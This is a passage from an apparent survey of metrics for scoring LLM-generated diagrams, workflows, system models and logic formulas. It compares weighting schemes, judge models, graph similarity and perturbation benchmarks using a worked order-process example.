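| Paraphrased labels | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Missing step | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Swapped labels | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

The version with swapped labels has no correct edges, but it averages 0.66 because its text and node scores are almost perfect. The product and the minimum both give it 0. All three methods still rank the reversed edge above the harmless paraphrase because BLEU does, so switching between them doesn't correct BLEU's error.

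Without BLEU, a weighted sum of 40% node F1 and 60% edge F1 gives 0.85 to the version with the reversed edge, 0.40 to the version with swapped labels, and 1 to both harmless versions. Multiplying the two F1 scores instead gives the reversed-edge version 0.75 and the swapped-label version 0. In the weighted sum, a diagram can get at most 0.40 from its labels alone, and the swapped-label version gets all of it. The sum also lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other. With these weights, a gain of 0.15 in node F1 offsets a loss of 0.10 in edge F1.

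Multiplying scores has its own drawbacks. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, which looks much worse than any of them, although taking the fifth root restores the scale. A single zero also makes the whole product zero, so a diagram with all the right steps but no correct edges gets the same score as an empty file.

### Validity gates

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Conceptual Models*, Vasic, Reitemeyer and Fill combine a pass/fail check on the whole output with scores for its parts. They discard any output that contains a syntax error. They then convert the remaining models, whatever their notation, into sets of objects, data values and triples, and compute precision, recall and F1 for each set.

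They demonstrated the scoring on descriptions of 20 paintings, which three language models turned into knowledge graphs. Every graph passed the gate. The average F1 scores were:

| Model | Objects | Data values | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.2 | 88.1 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.5 | 82.1 | 94.2 |

The profile shows that gpt-oss-120b was weakest on data values, such as dates and materials, although it scored highest on objects. A single average would put it about two points behind the others without showing why. Vasic and colleagues present these results only as an illustration, and the scores for data values varied widely between paintings.

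A gate can reject good work for trivial reasons. When Vasic and colleagues applied their gate to business architecture diagrams, most of the failures came from extra text before or after the code, or from element types that don't exist in the notation. A program could strip the extra text before checking the code.

Discarding failed outputs instead of scoring them zero can also change how models rank. In the Olympiad-geometry benchmark, where the judge graded only the figures that rendered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fourth. If the failures counted as zero, Gemini would come first with 25.2 and Claude fourth with 13.7, because more than twice as many of Gemini's figures compiled. Evaluators who discard invalid files therefore need to report how many they discarded.

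### ChartArena: weighted nodes and edges

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChartArena*, tested how well models recover the content of 2,400 charts, including 300 flowcharts and 300 mind maps. Outputs that cannot be parsed get zero. For flowcharts, the score is:

- score = 0.6 × edge match + 0.4 × node match

The program pairs nodes by the similarity of their labels, using the Hungarian algorithm, and pairs edges separately. The similarity of two edges is the average of the similarities of their sources, targets and labels. Two edges without labels get the maximum label similarity. The program ignores pairs below a threshold, adds up the remaining similarities and divides the sum by the number of nodes or edges in the larger graph.

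The threshold can matter more than the weights. At the strict setting, a pair must match perfectly. At the most lenient setting, which the main results use, a similarity of 0.6 is enough. An unlabelled edge with one correct end always scores at least 0.67, so it counts. With the usual Python measure of text similarity, the order process would get:

| Change | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed edge | 0.85 | 0.95 |
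| Swapped labels | 0.40 | 0.88 |

All four edges in the swapped version are wrong, but each shares one end with a reference edge, so the lenient setting gives the diagram most of the credit. The main results average the share of diagrams that reach each of ten pass marks, from 0.50 to 0.95. The swapped version would reach eight of these marks at the lenient setting and none at the strict one.

The results on real diagrams also depend heavily on strictness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 75.2 on flowcharts and mind maps at the lenient setting and 42.8 at the strict one. Only 15.8% of its outputs matched the reference exactly. Judging by the lenient score, it recovered most of the content, but its outputs were seldom accurate enough to use without checking.

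Mind maps are trees, so the program compares their paths from the root instead of separate nodes and edges. The order process is also a tree, with five such paths, from "receive order" alone to "receive order -> check stock -> charge card -> ship order". After the label swap, only the first path still matches exactly. Each path includes a node and everything above it, so an error near the root affects the whole branch below it.

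Peng and colleagues tested the weights by rescoring 17 models on flowcharts with five weightings, which gave edges from 20% to 80% of the weight. The rankings barely changed (their rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.98), but some close pairs changed places. Qwen2.5-VL-72B led GPT-5 by 49.9 to 46.7 when edges had 20% of the weight, and trailed it by 45.7 to 47.2 when they had 80%.

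Models that recover nodes well usually recover edges well too, so most weightings rank them in a similar order. But an individual diagram's score can change a lot with the weights if its node and edge scores differ widely. At the strict setting, for example, the order process with swapped labels would score 0.8 with 20% of the weight on edges and 0.2 with 80%.

### Flowchart2Mermaid: counts, text similarity and a judge

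Deka and Devereux (2025), in *Flowchart2Mermaid*, built a tool that converts pictures of flowcharts into Mermaid code. They tested five models on 200 flowcharts and reported a profile of three kinds of score:

- precision, recall and F1 for nodes and edges, which GPT-4.1 counted after reading both files
- the cosine similarity between Sentence-BERT vectors for the two complete files
- five grades from GPT-4.1, for structure, flow, syntax, meaning and completeness

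Some of the results were:

| Model | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Cosine | Structure grade | Completeness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.858 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.863 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| GPT-4o | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.954 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.908 | 0.831 | 0.861 |

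Cosine similarity ranks the five models in the reverse order of edge F1. GPT-4o-mini made the most mistakes in its connections but wrote the files most similar to the references. Averaging the two scores would shrink GPT-4o-mini's gap behind GPT-4.1-mini from 0.24 on edge F1 alone to 0.09. Reporting them separately shows this disagreement.

An override in the prompt requires the judge, GPT-4.1, to give full marks on all five grades if it concludes that the output could be fully reconstructed into a valid diagram with the reference's structure and meaning. Deka and Devereux describe this as allowing for minor edits that preserve the structure, but the prompt doesn't specify how much repair is acceptable. Even a file that doesn't render could get full marks for syntax. The override doesn't apply to the F1 scores or the cosine, so a reader can still compare them with the grades.

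The five grades also provide less information than five independent grades would. For every model, the average grades for structure, flow and meaning are within 0.002 of one another. This is partly because the override sets all the grades to the maximum at once. These three grades may also mostly reflect a single overall assessment by the judge. If so, adding up the five grades would count that assessment three times.

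### SysMEval: claims as parts

A judge can also divide an artifact into parts. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 151 requests for system models in SysML, a language engineers use to describe the structure and behaviour of systems. In its metric, SysMEval, GPT-4.1 breaks the generated model and the reference into small claims, such as "the traffic signal has a colour". It then checks whether the reference supports each generated claim and whether the generated model supports each reference claim, which gives precision, recall and F1 for claims instead of nodes or edges.

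This allows for different names and a different order, and it works for elements that don't fit neatly into a graph. Every claim has equal weight, so the balance between kinds of content depends on how the judge divides the artifact. If the judge divides the order process into five claims about steps and four about connections, the reversed edge scores 0.89 and the swapped labels score 0.56. If it also writes a claim about each step's position, errors in the connections count for more. Two runs of the judge could therefore weight the same diagram differently.

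The scores for five of the models were:

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0 | 69 | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.6 | 62 | 70 | 56 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.4 | 66 | 66 | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 65 | 71 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.2 | 59 | 53 | 59 | 56 |

DeepSeek R1 led on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore but not on SysMEval's F1. Its published F1 of 53 looks too low, because the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 58 and 60, is 59. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Opus's F1 should be 62. The other 15 models' F1 scores match their precision and recall to within a point. With both scores corrected, Claude and Qwen3-32B would be almost tied for first and DeepSeek would be third.

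In tests by Jin and colleagues, two additions to the prompt each raised Claude 3 Opus's BLEU score but lowered its precision or recall on claims. Adding the formal grammar of SysML raised BLEU from 2.6 to 10.2 and lowered precision from 70 to 57. Adding a worked example raised BLEU to 6.1 and lowered recall from 56 to 47. A score that combined BLEU with SysMEval could therefore stay the same while the content got worse.

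### What a judge adds

A language model is useful for recognising paraphrased labels but less suitable for counting. Once it has paired the labels, a short program can compute F1 for the connections exactly and get the same result every time.

Some evaluators of Mermaid sequence diagrams, which show the messages between parts of a system, rely on a language-model judge alone. This avoids choosing weights, but the trade-offs then depend on the model and may change with a new version. Vasic and colleagues cite a study by Ibáñez, Barrón-Estrada and Zatarain-Cabada, which found that language models graded UML class diagrams less reliably than experts.

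### Weisfeiler–Leman similarity

Another approach starts with individual nodes and takes in more of the graph in each round. It is based on a procedure that the mathematicians Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968:

1. In round 0, each node has its own label.
2. In each later round, every node gets a new label made from its current label and those of its neighbours. For a directed graph, the program keeps incoming and outgoing neighbours separate.
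3. After each round, the program counts how many node labels the two graphs share.

After one round, a node's label describes its immediate surroundings, and after two it also describes the neighbours' neighbours. A node matches only if everything within that distance is the same in both graphs.

In the reference order process, "ship order" becomes "ship order, after charge card" in round 1. Reversing the edge between "check stock" and "charge card" doesn't change this label, but it does change the labels of the two steps that the edge joins. In round 2, the error reaches the other three steps. The table counts the matching nodes and averages the F1 from the three rounds, assuming that a program has already paired the paraphrased labels:

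| Change | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reversed edge | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased labels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Missing step | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Swapped labels | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

This puts all five versions in a sensible order, and each round is quick to compute even for large graphs. Adding more rounds gives the wider structure more weight.

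Pairing the labels first is essential. If the only change were "check stock" to "verify inventory" and the program treated the two labels as different, the matches would be 4, 1 and 0, and the average would be 0.33, the same as for the swapped labels. The method also can't distinguish some graphs whose nodes all have the same label, such as a ring of six nodes and two separate rings of three.

*Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026) uses a similar idea with embeddings. It adds the neighbours' labels to each node's label, converts the result to a vector and finds the best one-to-one matching between the two models. This resembles one Weisfeiler–Leman round, except that similar wording gets partial credit. The formula puts all the neighbours in one group, so if that includes both incoming and outgoing ones, reversing an edge has no effect. The overall score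 is the plain average of five kinds of similarity.

### When one part changes the whole meaning

Some parts matter far more than their share of the graph. Siddiqi (2026), in *FOLBench*, gives the example of two sentence graphs that are 95% identical, except that one lacks the marker for "not". Their Smatch score would stay at about 0.95, although the sentences contradict each other. The example is hypothetical, but the score is realistic, since a graph of ten triples that loses one has an F1 of 0.947.

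FOLBench compares sentences after translating them into first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". It computes six scores. Three check particular parts:

- whether each relation has the right arguments
- whether "all" and "some" cover the right parts of the formula
- whether each variable belongs to the right "all" or "some"

The other three compare the whole formula, using tree edit distance, the best pairing of nodes, and a test that gives 1 if the two formulas have the same standard form and 0 otherwise. This test detects a missing "not" in a formula of any length. Siddiqi also includes a weighted composite of the scores but doesn't state the weights. In a composite, five high scores could hide the zero from the equivalence test, as the average for the swapped labels hides the edge F1 of 0.

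The part-level scores have gaps too. The argument score is meant to detect swaps, such as "Alice is Bob's parent" for "Bob is Alice's parent". As printed, its formula counts the arguments that two relations share without checking their order, so this swap would get a full score. The released software may check the order, and the equivalence test would catch the error in any case.

The *FOLBench* abstract reports a strong correlation with expert judgement, but the paper gives no figures for it. Its experiments group sentence pairs by their six scores and leave out the composite score, so they don't show whether the weights work.

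### Where the weights come from

Designers chose most published weights rather than fitting them to human ratings. Peng and colleagues argue that edges deserve more weight because one misrouted arrow can invalidate a flowchart. They also found that edge scores separated strong models from weak ones more clearly. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that an edge weight of 0.6 matches how people would rate the diagrams. SysMEval weights all claims equally, and the BPMN score weights its five similarities equally. Ren and colleagues did compare CodeBLEU's weights with human ratings, but with only three or four systems per task.

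The stated weights can also be misleading, because a component whose scores hardly vary between systems has little effect on their ranking, even if its weight is large. *SciFlow-Bench* reports averages consistent with an overall score weighted 40% graph, 30% text and 30% image. Gemini 3 Pro Image leads SDXL by 0.224 on that score, but the graph component accounts for only 0.041 of that lead, because graph scores were low for every system.

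To fit weights properly, evaluators would need human ratings of a varied set of artifacts, and would need to test the weights on artifacts left out of the fitting. The set would have to include cases where the components disagree, such as correct labels with wrong edges, because many weightings fit equally well when all the scores rise and fall together. The raters would also need a specific question to answer, because people checking whether a process is safe to run may care most about its connections, while people who want a first draft to edit may care more about whether all the steps are there.

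## Testing the metrics with controlled damage

Researchers test metrics in two main ways. In a perturbation test, they alter references in known ways and by known amounts, then record how the score changes. In the other kind of test, they have people rate generated artifacts and measure how well the metric's scores correlate with the ratings.

A perturbation test isolates one kind of error. If the only change is the direction of one arrow, that change must have caused any drop in the score. A program can produce thousands of such cases. But the test covers only the errors its designers thought of, and they also decide how serious each one is.

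Human ratings cover the errors that models make and reflect how much people mind them. They don't show which errors a metric responds to, and the samples are often small. DiagramEval's correlations, for example, are based on 50 diagrams. A metric can also look good because the serious errors in the sample happen to change a lot of text. For this reason, metrics that did fairly well on ordinary pairs of programs failed on LoCaL.

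### WorkflowPerturb

*WorkflowPerturb* grew out of a problem with LLEXUS, a system Microsoft had run for more than two years to turn written troubleshooting guides into workflows that respond to incidents. Changing the model or prompt often changed the workflows, and engineers had to decide whether the new ones were still safe to use.

The benchmark starts from 4,973 reference workflows from WorfBench, each with at least five steps. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, produced 44,757 altered versions by removing, merging or paraphrasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. Programs checked the number of changes, and the researchers inspected 90 versions by hand and found that 89 followed the instructions.

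The study tests seven metrics:

- Graph F1 and Chain F1, WorfBench's scores for the graph and for the steps as a list
- BLEU, and GLEU, a relative of BLEU that also takes recall into account
- BERTScore
- Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the steps: the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs
- a grade from GPT-4o, converted to a scale from 0 to 1

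The average scores at 10%, 30% and 50% were:

| Metric | Steps missing | Steps merged | Steps paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.52 |
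| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o's grade | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

BLEU falls fastest when steps are missing, but it also falls when steps are merged or reworded. A score of about 0.5 can mean that 30% of the steps are missing, that half have been merged, or that half have been harmlessly reworded. *WorkflowPerturb* therefore doesn't recommend BLEU for detecting missing steps.

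Kendall's τ and GPT-4o's grade separate harmless from harmful changes best. Both average at least 0.98 for paraphrases and at most 0.81 for damaged workflows. Graph F1 is lower for the heaviest paraphrases (0.85) than for the lightest deletions (0.90), so its scores for harmless and harmful changes overlap. GPT-4o's grade is less useful for measuring how much is missing, because it barely falls as the share deleted rises from 30% to 50%.

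### What the scores are counting

Most of these workflows are short, with a median of six steps, and the benchmark rounds up the number of steps to change. At the 10% level, a six-step workflow therefore loses one step, or 17% of the total. If m of n steps are missing and all the others match, then:

- F1 = 2(n − m) / (2n − m)

For workflows of five and six steps, this gives 0.89 and 0.91 at the lightest level, 0.75 and 0.80 at the middle level, and 0.57 and 0.67 at the heaviest. The reported averages are very close to these values, so Graph F1 mostly measures how many steps are left.

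By definition, Graph F1 should often be stricter than Chain F1, which checks only the order of the steps. Removing a step from the middle of a chain and closing the gap directly connects two steps that are not directly connected in the reference. Graph F1 should then exclude one of those two steps as well, which would lower the score of a six-step workflow from 0.91 to 0.73. Yet the two metrics never differ by more than 0.01 in the table. Either nearly all the changes were at the ends of the workflows, or the check on connections had little effect.

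The results for Kendall's τ are also surprising, because removing steps doesn't reorder the others. By the printed definition, which uses only matched steps, τ should stay at 1. The reported values are 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44, close to the share of steps left in workflows of five or six steps. The program probably lowers τ for unmatched steps. If so, τ's good results come from counting steps rather than checking their order.

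BERTScore's odd rise from 0.68 to 0.72 comes from how the program pairs steps. It compares the first step in one list with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter list ends. If the order process is a list of five steps, deleting the last one, "ship order", leaves four perfect matches, but deleting the first, "receive order", pairs every remaining step with the wrong one. Heavier deletions leave fewer pairs (3.0 on average, compared with 5.5 at the lightest level), and these come from the start of the list, where steps have moved least. Shifted pairs may also explain the very low scores for merged steps, which *WorkflowPerturb* attributes to their broader wording.

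Paraphrasing a step doesn't change the graph's connections, but it can prevent the program from matching that step to the reference. Graph F1 falls below 1 for 20% of the lightest paraphrases and 59% of the heaviest, with a low of 0.27. The program matches steps only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, while WorfBench's threshold was 0.6. Nikiema and colleagues found that encoders of this kind can score negated sentences above ones reworded with synonyms, so raising the threshold may reject many correct paraphrases before it rejects opposites. *WorkflowPerturb* did not test other thresholds.

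### Alarm thresholds

*WorkflowPerturb* recommends a main metric and an alarm threshold for each kind of change. The table shows the percentage of workflows that each rule flags:

| Steps changed | Rule for missing steps: Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 | Rule for merged steps: Kendall's τ below 0.65 | Rule for new descriptions: BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missing | 2.9 | 4.3 | 13.5 |
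| 30% missing | 58.4 | 70.5 | 92.2 |
| 50% missing | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% merged | 15.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| 30% merged | 77.9 | 89.7 | 40.5 |
| 50% merged | 99.9 | 100 | 83.0 |
| 10% paraphrased | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 30% paraphrased | 9.8 | 1.4 | 58.8 |
| 50% paraphrased | 21.5 | 1.7 | 91.8 |

The rule for detecting missing steps fails to catch 41.6% of the workflows that lost 30% of their steps. Its threshold is close to the average score at that level of damage, so many workflows score above it. For short workflows, the result can depend on length. A six-step workflow that loses two steps scores 0.80 and passes, while a seven-step workflow that loses three scores 0.73 and fails.

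The rule for merged steps detects missing steps better than the rule designed for missing steps. It flags 70.5% of the 30% deletions and wrongly flags only 1.7% of the heaviest paraphrases, compared with 21.5% for the missing-step rule. The rule for new descriptions is harder to justify. New descriptions count as harmless in the benchmark, so by that standard every paraphrased workflow this rule flags is a false positive.

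The thresholds are meant to let 10% damage pass, even though 10% of a short workflow is a whole step. With Graph F1, the order process passes both when "notify customer" is missing (0.89) and when the reversed edge stops the goods from shipping (0.80).

### Errors outside the test

The target scores count how many steps changed without weighting them by importance, so losing "charge card" counts the same as losing "notify customer". Treating merged steps as damage makes sense for LLEXUS, where each step should use one tool, but a reader of a flowchart may not mind them. The researchers collected no human ratings of severity and did not run the workflows.

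The benchmark's biggest gap is that no version has a reversed or otherwise wrong dependency. It also has no versions with added, duplicated or reordered steps, or with wrong tools. Its BLEU and BERTScore programs read only the step descriptions, so reversing an edge would not change their scores if the descriptions stayed in the same order.

Matejczyk and Aparício did include rewired edges when they tested their own edit distance for n8n workflows. For the 813 workflows with complete results, the average distances were:

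| Change | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Renamed nodes or reordered file | 0.00001 |
| One changed setting | 0.00008 |
| Node added or deleted, or edge rewired | 0.346 |
| Different node type, or larger structural change | 0.584 |

The metric ignores harmless changes and responds to structural ones, but the results don't show rewired edges separately or include other metrics for comparison. Another weakness is that a changed setting barely increases the distance. The metric averages over 2,930 possible settings, so one wrong value, such as the wrong account for a payment, can add at most 0.00009.

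### Metrics for first-order logic

Logical formulas allow sharper tests, because changing one symbol can reverse the meaning. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) altered 1,689 formulas from FOLIO, a dataset of sentences with expert translations into first-order logic. They tested six metrics, including Smatch++ and a logical-equivalence score that compares truth tables.

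The table gives average scores for four of the metrics and for BLEU combined with Smatch++. Lower scores mean that the metric responded more strongly:

| Change | BLEU | Truth tables | BERTScore | Smatch++ | BLEU + Smatch++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" and "some" swapped | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| "And" and "or" swapped | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
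| Logical operators removed | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Names replaced with letters | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Swapping "all" and "some" hardly lowered any score. Only 61% of the FOLIO formulas could be changed this way, which may have raised the averages. But in a second dataset, MALLS, 99% of the formulas could be changed, and every metric still averaged at least 0.94.

Smatch++ responded most to negation, but BLEU did better on the other connectives. In a short formula, one new symbol breaks several n-grams but may change only one label in the graph. BLEU also fell furthest when the researchers replaced the names with letters. That change leaves the logical structure the same, so BLEU's sensitivity to it is an advantage only if the names matter.

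Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that combining metrics improves sensitivity. But for negation, the combined score of 0.53 is the average of 0.68 and 0.38, so it is less sensitive than Smatch++ alone. The combination avoids the worst result for each change but never does better than the more sensitive of the two metrics.

They also asked GPT-4o for three translations of each sentence and compared each metric's ranking of them with o3-mini's. They chose o3-mini because it agreed best with human rankings of 87 examples. The typical error in rank on FOLIO was 0.85 for BERTScore, 0.98 for Smatch++ and 1.13 for the truth-table score, compared with about 1.15 for random ranking. BERTScore agreed best with o3-mini, although its scores barely changed for most of the deliberate errors. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's translations often differed more in names, such as `Eel` and `IsEel`, than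 in logic.

These deliberate changes test sensitivity but not invariance, so a simple exact-match test would have come first. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, added formulas that a theorem prover had confirmed as equivalent to their references. They also tested their own metric, SIV, which turns the reference into two sets of statements: some that the generated formula must imply, and some that it must not. The average scores were:

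| Generated formula | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch++ | SIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent but written differently | 0.485 | 0.872 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claims too much | 0.396 | 0.815 | 0.806 | 0.929 |
| Claims too little | 0.315 | 0.729 | 0.629 | 0.442 |
| Claims too little and has the wrong form | 0.397 | 0.822 | 0.740 | 0.052 |

The equivalent formulas scored below 0.5 on BLEU, mostly because their notation differed. Writing both formulas with the same program raised the score to 1. All three older metrics scored the last group higher than the group before it, because changing a quantifier preserves more text than deleting part of a formula. However, the "claims too little" group has only 25 formulas, and the researchers decided which group was worse.

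Smatch++'s strong response to negation also depends on how the formula is negated. Thatikonda and colleagues changed the predicates throughout each formula, but when Suo and Emami negated the whole formula at once, Smatch++ still averaged 0.864.

The evidence from real translations is weaker. Suo and Emami compared correct and incorrect translations whose names were similar to those in the reference. A correct translation outscored an incorrect one 84% of the time with SIV, 81% with Smatch++ and 71% with BLEU. Only 10 of the 185 translations were incorrect, too few to tell which of the best metrics is better.

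### Several valid references

All these tests measure distance from one reference, but many requests have several correct answers. If the shop may notify the customer after shipping, a diagram that does so gets an edge F1 of 0.75, the same as the diagram in which the goods never ship.

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this problem for code that sets up cloud services. It argues that comparisons between methods are still informative because every method is scored against the same reference. This is true only if the methods are equally likely to make the reference's design choices, and a model fine-tuned on similar references is more likely to make them.

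In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw software architectures from written requirements for 68 projects. No system's average edge F1 exceeded 0.18, although the valid diagrams covered 67–85% of the reference components. Of the 233 missed reference edges that the researchers checked, 28% could not be inferred from the requirements. But keeping only the directly inferable edges raised overall edge F1 to just 0.11, so unpredictable choices in each project's single reference explain only part of the low scores.

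The simplest remedy is to collect several references and use the best match:

- score = the highest of metric(generated, reference 1), metric(generated, reference 2), and so on

With a second reference for late notification, the valid diagram would score 1 and the one with the reversed edge would stay at 0.75. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) took this approach for science and mathematics problems with images, and found that the same reasoning could get very different scores against different correct solutions. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) used a stricter version that gives 1 for an exact match with any valid structure and 0 otherwise. For sewing instructions, Geiger and colleagues generated the valid alternatives from rules, but few kinds of artifact have such complete rules. Adding references can raise a score but never lower it, so results on tasks with different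 numbers of references are not directly comparable.

Another remedy, from Li and colleagues, allows for different levels of detail by letting one generated component match several reference components, or the reverse. If a model combines "check stock" and "charge card", this matching would give an edge F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.57 or 0.29 under one-to-one matching. But a single box labelled "handle the order" could match all five steps and get a perfect node score, even though it would have no correct edges.

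A prover can sometimes show that two versions of a formal artifact are equivalent. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One generated specification for finding a whole-number square root was provably equivalent to the reference but scored only 0.435 on tree-edit similarity, partly because the metric compared the name of a definition with a formula written out in full.

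A prover can compare two formulas only if their names correspond, so *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) matches the names first. Failing to find a proof of equivalence also doesn't show that two formulas differ. For example, Nair and colleagues' program found no proof that "the result equals x + y" was equivalent to a reference requiring the result minus x minus y to be zero. SIV gives partial credit but still depends on a single reference.

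The usefulness of a proof also depends on whether the reference is correct. In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, the reference for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it accepts 999 as the area when the base is 2 and the height is 3. A correct specification cannot be equivalent to this reference. Suo and Emami found errors in 16 of the 150 FOLIO references they checked.

Business process models can sometimes be compared by running them instead. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) runs different models generated from the same clinical document on the same simulated patients and compares the overall results. The paper does this to detect ambiguous descriptions, but the same method could compare a generated process with a reference. In a simulation of the shop, sending the notification after shipping would leave the numbers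 of charged, shipped and notified orders unchanged, while the reversed edge would reduce shipments to zero. To detect the swapped labels, the simulation would have to include orders for out-of-stock goods, because only those customers would pay for something the shop can't send.
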